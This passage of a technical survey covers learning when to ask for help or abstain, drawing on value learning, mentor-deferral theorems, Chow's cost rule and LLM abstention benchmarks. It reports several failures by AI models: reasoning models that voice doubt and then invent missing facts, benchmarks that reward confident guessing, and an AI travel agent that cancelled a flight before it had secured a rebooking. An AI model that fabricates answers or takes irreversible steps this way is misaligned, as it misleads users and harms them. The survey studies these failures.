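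A year later, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can. The paper calls a choice like the one in Kosoy's example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Regret now compares separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

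The proof builds its learner in three steps, starting with an ordinary learner that finds out the right answer every round. It then limits feedback to a random 3% of rounds, which leads to roughly 33 times as many mistakes because most go unnoticed. Finally, it adds the check for unfamiliar cases, which makes each mistake nearly harmless, as before.

The third step requires no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. One is the reward lost because the agent takes worse actions than the mentor would in the states it reaches. The other is the reward lost because it reaches worse states than the mentor would have. To bound the second part, they treat a departure from the mentor's likely path as the "catastrophe". An agent that keeps the total chance of such a departure below a small δ loses at most about δT, because it can lose no more than T even if the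 departure is fatal. This works because the agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Its guarantee therefore covers every definition that satisfies local generalization.

Queries and regret are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds with at most one unit of reward per round, that is about 32,000 queries and 32,000 units of lost reward for n = 1, and about 534,000 of each for n = 10, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The authors acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. An initial set of recorded examples might help a lot, because the agent wouldn't have to get all its experience by asking.

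They also defend local generalization. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If doctors found that the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would break the assumption, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, only how far the present case is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

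This only moves the difficulty, because someone, or some program, still has to recognise when two cases that look alike differ in the way that matters. The paper compares this to perfectly detecting unfamiliar inputs, which it calls a major open problem. A person's cut-off may well separate such cases if it marks a legal limit or the point at which a friend would feel betrayed.

### A safe default and nobody to ask

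A mentor isn't always available, especially if millions of copies of a system are running. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that has no one to ask but can always do nothing. In each round it sees a case and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in the most familiar case, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that case. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted.

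The first impossibility result concerns agents that aren't cautious enough. Suppose most cases are familiar but a few are so strange that the average distance is infinite, as can happen with very heavy-tailed distributions. If the reward falls steadily with distance, an agent that acts in the first round regardless of the case has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once, so they fail immediately.

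The second result limits what caution can achieve. Suppose the horizon is a million rounds, L is 1 and every case lies at a distance of a million. As far as the agent knows, acting might earn 1 every time or lose 999,999 every time. Trying once to find out could lose about as much as the agent could gain in a million rounds, but never trying could mean missing out on a million. No algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to the horizon here, and the sensible choice is to abstain forever.

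Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar case. The agent always abstains outside this region. It divides the inside into small boxes and acts in each box until the results show that acting there does harm on average. The region's radius is ln T, about 14 for a million rounds, so with L = 1 a single experiment can lose up to about 14 times the largest possible gain. The designer must be willing to treat a loss that large as recoverable.

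For any fixed source of random cases, average regret goes to zero, but the bound is only useful over long horizons. With one-dimensional cases, it is of order T^(2/3)·(ln T)², plus the expected number of cases outside the trusted region. Ignoring constants, the first term is 1.9 million for a million rounds, while an agent that always abstains never loses more than a million. The bound improves on always abstaining only after about 25 million rounds. Liaw and Plaut's model also leaves out real traps, which an agent can never recover from. They point out that no error in the model is irreparable, since a long enough horizon can make up for any finite loss.

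The model also needs a default that is harmless in every case. Doing nothing is harmless for an assistant that hasn't yet sent a payment, but not for a car in the fast lane.

### Deferring when plausible models disagree

An agent can keep a list of hypotheses about how the world works instead of measuring distances, and hand control to a mentor when the hypotheses differ on what is safe. Kosoy's agent does this with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor. The mentor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least a small chance, ε, of taking the best long-run action.

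The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. If even one surviving hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action, the agent lets the mentor decide and watches.

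This can't go on forever because each handover tests the hypotheses against each other. The hypothesis the agent is following implies that the mentor takes the action at least a fraction ε of the time, while another implies that the mentor never takes it. Seeing the mentor take the action refutes the second hypothesis, and seeing the mentor do something else makes the first a little less likely. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, with a small risk of dropping the true one.

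Over about a million rounds, the agent hands control to its mentor on the order of 32 times and loses about 32,000 units of reward, ignoring all other factors. It can also end up performing better than the mentor. A mentor who picks randomly among safe actions is enough, because the agent uses the mentor only to learn what is safe and works out the best policy itself.

But the ignored factors include the number of hypotheses, N. Kosoy's worst-case guarantee becomes informative only when the horizon exceeds roughly N⁶ rounds, which is a million for ten hypotheses and more than 10¹⁸ for 1,024. If all hypotheses are equally likely and only average performance over them matters, N² rounds are enough, or about a million for 1,024 hypotheses. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

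*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a much larger set of hypotheses. Its agent can start with every computable model of the world, each with a prior probability. At each step, the agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

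To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even be able to recognise it. For any event E, we can define a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough to keep this model in the set, any action that would cause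 E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

The probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole life is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of the gloomy model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999999%. An agent that pessimistic also takes seriously a vast number of models in which some harmless novelty is fatal. If its models were the assistant's 1,024 cut-offs, equally likely at first, any β above 1,023/1,024 would keep all the surviving cut-offs in the set. The agent would then let an action through on its own authority only if every one of them allowed it, which is how a KWIK learner behaves.

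The guarantee covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor once shares a private document by accident, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The guarantee also applies to good events, so the agent can't be the first to do anything useful that is about as complex as the disasters it is kept from causing.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They give no rate for either result. The reward comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so the guarantee can hold even if the agent is already in a trap. Avoiding traps therefore depends on the theorem about precedents. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee has similar long-run guarantees. It leaves all exploration to the mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more.

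Both Bayesian agents need the true model to have a positive prior probability. This assumption is easy to accept if the prior covers every computable model, but the calculations are then impossible in practice. Kosoy's short list is easier to handle but may leave out the true model. Plaut and colleagues avoid priors over worlds for this reason, but they make a similar assumption, since their agents must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's.

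## What if human values lie outside the learner's hypotheses?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true one. Nobody can check this assumption for a person's values, because those values are what the learner is supposed to find out.

### Unanimous and wrong

Suppose an assistant pays a person's bills and considers three possible rules: the person wants payments stopped above $100, $200 or $500. The person actually wants every payment above $200 and every payment to a stranger stopped. The assistant uses the enumeration algorithm, so it asks whenever the remaining rules disagree.

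The first payment is $150 to the landlord. The $100 rule would stop it and the others wouldn't, so the assistant asks. The person allows the payment, which removes the $100 rule. The second payment is $300 to a plumber the person knows. The two remaining rules disagree, the person says "stop", and only the $200 rule is left. The assistant never asks again, and it pays a fraudster who requests $180.

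The person answered both questions honestly and correctly. Balsubramani explains that the algorithm's predictions are right because the true hypothesis never leaves the list, but in this example it was never on the list. The limit of |H| − 1 questions holds even when the true hypothesis is missing, so the assistant still stops asking after two.

The learner also never gets a sign that anything is wrong. It queries the person only when two remaining rules disagree, and if the answer is yes or no, one of those rules must match the answer. The list therefore never becomes empty, however badly the rules describe the person. A longer list helps only if some rule on it takes the recipient into account. Arbital's learner with 100 experts has the same weakness, since it predicts confidently whenever all the experts with good records make the same error.

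One remedy is to check some unanimous predictions at random, as Gangrade and colleagues' learner does with disputed ones. The assistant may still pay many strangers before a check shows that its list is wrong, and the check won't show what is missing.

### What the repairs cost

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow even the learner's best hypothesis to be off by some amount. They show that an efficient learner in this setting still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, as in the original KWIK framework, but that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

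An allowance for approximation works when the hypotheses get the person's values slightly wrong in every case. The payment rules are exactly right about people the person knows and completely wrong about strangers, so it doesn't suit them. *Online Learning with Abstention* bounds regret instead, but regret doesn't count errors that the best rule also makes, such as paying every small fraudulent request.

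Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a person whose answers fit some hypothesis except in at most l cases. They prove that no finite number of abstentions is enough for a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes, even when the class contains only one hypothesis. In the endless menu example, if the only hypothesis is that the guest likes everything, three disliked dishes are three exceptions, and a learner allowed only two mistakes may have to keep asking forever.

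For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, a learner must be allowed l + d mistakes to limit the number of questions it asks. If its hypotheses allow for two disliked dishes (d = 2) and the guest may depart from them on three more (l = 3), the guest may dislike five dishes in all. A learner allowed only four mistakes may then have to ask an unlimited number of questions. Randomising its answers doesn't help, because the same limits apply to the expected number of mistakes.

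Once the learner accepts l mistakes, a finite class becomes manageable again. For k allowed mistakes, with k at least l, Zhang and Chaudhuri limit the total of mistakes and abstentions to

e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)).

The table applies this to 1,024 hypotheses and three exceptions, with an endless supply of different requests.

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on mistakes plus abstentions |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
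| 3 | About 11,100 |
| 4 | 435 |
| 5 | 164 |

The learner has to know l, or an upper limit on it, in advance. That is plausible for a person with a few exceptions to a simple rule, but less plausible for the payment rules, where every new stranger is another exception.

### Hypotheses that leave some answers open

A designer may be able to describe part of a person's behaviour but know nothing about the rest. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) allows for this by letting each hypothesis give a set of possible answers. One example is a messaging app that suggests emojis. Several emojis may suit a conversation, and the app needs to learn which are plausible, not which one the user will pick.

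The learner also predicts a set. If α is its prediction for case x, y is the answer that follows and h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner makes an *overconfidence* mistake if its prediction leaves out the actual answer, and an *underconfidence* mistake if its prediction includes an answer that the true hypothesis rules out.

This flexibility can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose a guest always accepts one of 1,000 dishes, while the answer for every other dish depends on the guest's mood. An adversary offers the same dish repeatedly, and the guest accepts it each time, for as long as the learner predicts "yes or no". If this happens 999 times, the dish may be the one the guest always accepts, in which case all 999 predictions were underconfident. If the learner switches to "yes" before that, the guest declines, which is an overconfidence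 mistake, and the adversary moves on to another dish. Either way, the learner makes up to 999 mistakes within a million rounds. If each case had a single definite answer, halving would make at most nine mistakes on a class of this size.

Kosoy proves that an adversary can force at most |H| − 1 mistakes when the class H is finite. For infinite classes, the number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows roughly as √T over T rounds, or equals T. For an infinite version of the menu, it grows roughly as √T, and an adversary can force at least 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds.

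Letting hypotheses leave some answers open makes it easier for the class to contain the truth. Kosoy still assumes that it does, and reports that standard methods don't seem to extend to the agnostic case, where the class may not contain the truth. A hypothesis that leaves every answer open is never wrong, but it gives no guidance. A designer can include a more informative one, such as "for payments to strangers, either answer is possible", only after thinking of payments to strangers.

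### One pattern of behaviour, many values

At the other extreme, the designer could include every possible value function. The true one would be among them, but observation may never reveal which one it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person values. The other is a *planner* p, which turns values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

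Suppose someone pays for a gym every month and never goes. They may value fitness but be too optimistic about their future willpower, or they may like supporting the gym and be acting rationally. They might even want to be unfit and short of money, in which case their behavior achieves both.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent that assumes nothing about the planner can't, whatever it does, rule out a regret of at least half the largest possible.

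More observation doesn't help, because the agent is already assumed to predict the person perfectly in every situation. Amin and colleagues resolved a different ambiguity by designing new tasks. In their setting, the person always demonstrated the best action, so the planner was known.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

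- The person values nothing, and their planner simply produces the observed behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

Any explanation of the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these three contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation must also record which actions were errors, which makes it longer. Reversing the signs of its planner and reward gives an explanation of about the same length with opposite values. The argument isn't fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is shortest.

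The agent needs a *normative assumption*, a claim about the person's values or rationality that observation can't supply. The usual one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Another is that they have a particular bias, such as giving too little weight to the future. Researchers have used such assumptions to infer preferences and biases together. An agent can also learn directly how a person plans from tasks where someone has told it the person's goal, if it assumes that the person plans the same way in other tasks.

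Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. "I want to be fit" is evidence about values only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so. The learners in earlier sections rely on this assumption whenever they treat the person's answer as the right one. The assumption is reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share many like it, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

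A learner that only copies a mentor doesn't have to separate values from mistakes, because it can observe the mentor's policy. It therefore copies the mentor's mistakes too, such as paying for an unused gym membership.

### A slightly wrong model of the person

Any assumption about how people choose will be somewhat inaccurate. In the most common model, *noisy rationality*, a person picks the better of two options with odds of e^D to 1, where D is the difference in value. Suppose a person follows this model except that they choose at random one time in 50, and the assistant doesn't know about these lapses.

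When D is 1, the person picks the better option about 73% of the time, and the assistant infers a difference of 0.98, which is nearly right. When D is 10, the lapses limit the person's success rate to 99%, and the assistant infers a difference of only 4.6. It infers the same difference when D is 20. This small error hardly affects what the assistant infers about mild preferences, but it prevents the assistant from distinguishing something bad from something twice as bad.

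Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how large such distortions can be when the learner picks the reward parameters that make the observed choices most likely. Their negative result is for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose true rewards are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

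The demonstrations aren't an unusual sample either, since each one shows the action this person was most likely to take. But the construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, the person may be likely to steer by 10.0 degrees but not by 10.1.

Hong and colleagues then rule out such spikes by assuming that both the person's choices and the model's are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

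average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average modelling error.

The modelling error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant c is larger when choices reveal the rewards more clearly. If c is 1 and the modelling error is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, or a distance of 0.2. Halving that distance requires cutting the modelling error to a quarter.

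A simple navigation problem violates the assumption, but many natural biases satisfied it in the paper's experiments. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including tests with data from real people, small modelling errors did not produce large reward errors. This is encouraging for designers who keep improving their models of people. But the theorem also assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the model were right, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

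### Mentors who slip or change their minds

A careless answer can mislead a learner even when its list of hypotheses includes the right one. Suppose the person's cut-off is 400 on the scale with 1,023 steps, but they absent-mindedly allow an action at step 700. The enumeration algorithm deletes every cut-off below 700, including the right one. It will then allow all actions from step 401 to step 700 without asking.

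If the person slips at most l times, the learner can instead delete a hypothesis only after it has contradicted l + 1 answers. The true cut-off is then never deleted, so unanimous predictions are right. Each question adds a contradiction to at least one remaining hypothesis, so the learner asks at most (l + 1)|H| − 1 questions. For 1,024 cut-offs, the limit is 2,047 questions if the person slips at most once and 4,095 if they slip at most three times.

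So slips make the learner ask more questions but don't cause mistakes, while Zhang and Chaudhuri's exceptions cause mistakes that no number of questions can prevent. An exception reflects what the person wants, and a slip doesn't. If someone allows one payment to a stranger, the learner can't tell from that answer alone whether the person slipped or meant to make an exception for that stranger.

A change of mind is harder to detect. The enumeration algorithm stops asking questions once only one cut-off remains, so it would never detect that the person had become more cautious. To catch the change, it would have to keep asking about matters that seem settled, and the number of questions would then grow with the horizon.

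A guessing learner that is told the right answer every round does better. The halving algorithm can restart with all 1,024 cut-offs whenever its list becomes empty, which happens only if the person has changed their mind since the last restart. It makes at most 11 mistakes before each restart and 10 after the last one, so with three changes of mind it makes at most 43 mistakes.

### When the person has no complete ranking

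People can contradict themselves without making a mistake. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that they can be torn between aims they have no way of trading off. A value function that ranks every pair of outcomes misrepresents such people, however well it is learned.

The evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Four populations illustrate one theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In A, a small group of people have excellent lives. In B, those same people are slightly happier, and many others have lives barely worth living. C has as many people as B, all equally well off, with lives slightly better than the worst in B. D is the same size as C, and everyone in it is a little better off, though their lives are still barely worth living.

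Many people accept each of the following:

- B is at least as good as A, because it makes the original people happier and adds only lives worth living.
- C is at least as good as B, because it removes the inequality.
- D is better than C, because everyone is better off.
- A is at least as good as D, because excellent lives matter more than a large number of barely tolerable ones.

These four judgements form a cycle, so no ranking fits them all. If a learner's hypotheses are complete rankings, then after the first three judgements every remaining ranking would put D above A. The learner would predict this without asking, overriding the fourth judgement. If the same questions came in a different order, it would override a different one.

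Eckersley proposes two ways to represent such values. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. He proves that at least two pairs in the circle must then be unranked, because if only one were, the other comparisons would determine its ranking. The second assigns a probability to each complete ranking. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n judgements in a circle, so the judgements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25% here because n = 4.

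Eckersley suggests that a system should take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a clear margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. A KWIK learner, by contrast, asks because it lacks a fact that the person can supply, and it needs each fact only once. A person who is torn may have no settled answer to give, so the system can keep asking the same question forever. Eckersley accepts that no option in such cases is ideal, including doing nothing and choosing at random.

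Some philosophers respond to these theorems by giving up one of the judgements, for example by accepting that D is better than A. A complete ranking is then possible again. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one such choice into powerful systems while people disagree so deeply. He also conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to take power away from others, but offers no proof.

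### When a small error is harmless

Even a good learner will make some errors in estimating a person's values, but these do little damage if they are small for every outcome. If each outcome's learned value is within ε of its true value, the outcome the agent rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the agent overrates its choice by at most ε and underrates the best outcome by at most ε. With an error of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 0.02.

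That guarantee covers every outcome, including untested ones. Hong and colleagues' bound on reward parameters doesn't always provide it, and they note that some environments greatly amplify small disagreements about rewards. A low error rate guarantees even less, as in the railway example. Cross and colleagues extend that result to worlds that vary continuously. However small the limit on how often the learned values may differ noticeably from the true ones, some value function stays within it and still leads to the worst outcome. They construct one by adding a very thin spike at the worst state, which random testing will almost certainly miss.

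People who are easy to satisfy have more protection. Suppose there are 1,000 possible states, the person rates 50 of them as perfect, and the others vary in value. A value function whose pursuit leads to the worst state must be wrong about at least 51 states, because it must rate all 50 perfect states too low and the worst state too high. A test that allows errors on up to 5% of states would exclude it. Functions that lead to merely bad states may still pass.

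The agent may also know everything the person cares about but give those things the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant system that values both the number of meals it serves and customers' satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and abandon satisfaction. They prove that if such an agent always values more of each attribute, the worst it can do is the worst outcome on the *Pareto frontier*, where improving one attribute means sacrificing another. The error is harmless if the person would accept every outcome on that frontier.

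How much value the agent loses also depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose satisfaction should count twice as much as the number of meals, but the agent counts the number of meals twice as much as satisfaction. If the frontier is a quarter-circle, with each attribute running from 0 to 1, the agent achieves 80% of the best possible value. If it is a straight line, the agent serves as many meals as it can, ignores satisfaction, and achieves only 50%.

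Cross and colleagues expect that most of the natural functions that pass a strict test will be well aligned. They considered estimating the risk of a disastrous one by assuming that training favours simple functions, but how simple a function is again depends on the choice of programming language.

Their own suggestion is to limit how hard the agent optimises. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best-rated fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans and wrongly rates one disastrous plan highest. A full optimiser will certainly choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has a 1% chance of choosing it. But if the quantilizer faces a similar choice every day, the chance of at least one disaster within 100 days is about 63%.

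## When is a question cheaper than a mistake?

On the scale with 1,023 steps, 43 questions can spare a person nine mistakes. The questions may not be worth asking if each mistake takes only a moment to correct. If one of the nine would empty the person's bank account, even 1,023 questions would be worth asking. The choice therefore depends on the burden of each question and the harm from each mistake, as well as on the counts.

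### The break-even point

Suppose an assistant's best guess is wrong with probability q, a mistake costs L, and asking costs c. If the assistant acts on its guess, its expected loss is qL. If it asks and the person answers correctly, the loss is c. The assistant should therefore ask when

qL > c, or equivalently q > c/L.

This is Chow's rule, which Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces to a 1970 paper by Chow.

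An assistant that books hotel rooms can guess what a person wants or ask them. Answering a question takes the person two minutes, which they value at $1, and changing a wrong booking costs them $10 in time and fees. The assistant should ask when its chance of error is above 10%. If it is 95% sure, guessing costs the person $0.50 on average, half as much as answering a question.

Suppose the same assistant receives an invoice for $20,000 with new bank details. A question still costs $1, but money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back, so the break-even chance of fraud is 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%. An assistant that is 99.9% sure the invoice is genuine would lose $20 on average by paying, so it should ask.

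The rule in this form treats each decision separately, but an answer can also help with later ones. Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that the person doesn't mind a ground-floor room, so guessing loses $0.20 on average. If the assistant will book 50 such rooms and the person never complains, it would repeat a wrong guess 50 times. Guessing then has an expected loss of $10, and asking once at the start is worthwhile. If the person would complain the first time, the expected loss stays at $0.20 and guessing is cheaper.

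### When confidence is wrong

The assistant has to supply the probability of error that Chow's rule uses. A learner is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% sure. An overconfident hotel assistant that is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time never asks, and loses $3 per booking instead of $1. This is annoying, but the person will soon notice.

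With invoices, a much smaller error in confidence does more damage. Suppose the assistant is 99.999% sure of each invoice, but one in 1,000 is fraudulent. It estimates an expected loss of $0.20 from paying without asking, less than the cost of a question, but the true expected loss is $20. Over 1,000 invoices, asking every time would cost $1,000, while never asking would cost $20,000 on average. Until a fraudulent invoice arrives, every payment seems to confirm that the assistant was right not to ask.

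One person's invoices are too few to verify that an assistant errs less than once in 20,000 cases. Showing this with 95% confidence would require checking about 60,000 cases and finding no errors. For rare and expensive decisions, a fixed instruction such as "always ask before paying a new account" is safer than relying on any probability the assistant calculates.

### What else has to be true

So far a question has taken only two minutes of the person's time, which assumes that nothing bad happens while the assistant waits. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight first, found no suitable alternative, and reported that the rebooking had failed. Stopping would have been harmless before the cancellation, but afterwards it left the traveller with no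 flight. A safe default may therefore exist only up to a certain step, and the agent has to ask before taking that step.

Waiting for an answer can also cost money. Suppose the person takes three hours to reply, and there is a 30% chance that a fare that saves $200 disappears in the meantime. The expected cost of asking rises from $1 to $61. If a wrong ticket costs $300, the assistant should ask only when its chance of error exceeds about 20%, compared with 0.3% if the person could answer at once.

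The person must also be able to answer. If their answer leads to the same costly mistake with probability r, asking loses c + rL, and the rule becomes

(q − r)L > c.

An assistant that can recognise a forged invoice gets no help from asking a person who can't whether an invoice is forged. But that person may still be the only one who knows whether they ordered the goods, so the usefulness of asking them depends on the question.

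The system also has to choose questions worth asking. The one Soares imagined starts by asking about wind patterns, and may get too late to the important question of whether happy-looking human shapes need brains. Chow's rule gives the right order if the system knows how bad each mistake would be. The system may have no idea whether people prefer a breeze, but a mistake about that would do almost no harm, so even a 1% doubt about brains is worth raising first.

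The rule takes L as given, but how much brains matter compared with wind is one of the values the system is supposed to be learning. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people could already infer that they care more about brains than about wind, though its designers would still have to make it use that knowledge correctly. A present-day language model has been trained on enough text to get this example right. Ambiguities that nobody has written about are harder, and the payment assistant that did not account for strangers had this problem.

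Uncertainty about the goal is also a poor guide to what to ask when used on its own. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes an agent that asks only when it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve its later use of tools. Without the second condition, the agent could keep asking about things like the wind, because it would learn something from each answer even if that didn't help it act.

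### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train language models to follow Chow's rule, but the usual benchmarks for comparing models reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, guessing can never lower a model's score.

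Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains when unsure and 70 on average if it always guesses, so a developer who chooses between models by score will choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

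p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0,

which holds exactly when p > t. This is Chow's rule again: abstaining gives up one possible point, and a mistake leaves the model 1/(1 − t) points worse off than a right answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the guesser's expected score falls from 70 to −20, while the cautious model keeps its 60.

Better grading would still leave another source of errors. Before any such tuning, a language model learns to imitate a large body of text, and Kalai and colleagues show that this alone produces false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. One person's tastes are similarly hard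 to work out, because a model can't learn from any amount of general text whether this particular traveller minds a ground-floor room.

The scheme also gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues think matching penalties to real harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the application and the user. For value learning, this matching is the most important part of Chow's rule, and the scheme omits it.

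### Do models abstain when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 questions with no definite answer. In one question, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The main measure was how often models abstained when they should have. Some models did so almost every time on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but some almost never did on a medical set.

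Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters within the Llama family had almost no effect on abstention. Training two models for step-by-step reasoning made them abstain 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also from 2025, similarly finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

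These models are old by now, and a prompt listing the situations that call for abstention already helped them. But a higher rate of abstention is hard to interpret. *Know2Guess* (2026) makes models label each reply as an answer, a "don't know" or a policy refusal. Of its 1,200 questions, 240 have no supported answer. It treats a high "don't know" rate on those 240 as behaviour on one kind of test, not as proof that a model knows its own limits. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that abstention and refusal are distinct but not independent inside models, so a change meant to make a model abstain less can also weaken its safety refusals.

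Moon's November 2026 experiment tests Chow's rule directly. The prompts stated a threshold t and told models to abstain if their probability of being right was below it. The experiment mainly tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

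A model that considered nearly every answer less than 50% likely to be right could obey the rule and still show no change. That can't explain what happened without the extra line, where raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than a model that never answers. Moon also cites a 2026 case study led by Kalai in which four larger, frontier models abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than never answering.

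Taking the decision away from the model may work better. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert the reply into a probability, and had a program apply the threshold.

| Threshold t | Share answered, model decides | Accuracy of those answers | Share answered, program decides | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
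| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

In the two columns on the left, the prompt includes the "I abstain" line. The program responds to the threshold as it should, and at 0.5 it gains far more than the model. But the labelled examples came from the same questions as the test. When Moon calibrated the program on one trivia collection and used it on another, the program answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and did worse than if it had never answered. The invoice assistant faces the same problem when a new kind of fraud appears.

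Training the threshold into a model was also fragile. One model learned to answer only 1% of questions at t = 0.75, but it answered over 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words."

### Learning a threshold from complaints

A program could also keep adjusting its threshold while people use it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a system that either answers or says "I don't know". It gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer it gives, but never sees the right answer. The aim is to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate among its answers below a chosen level α, whatever questions come next.

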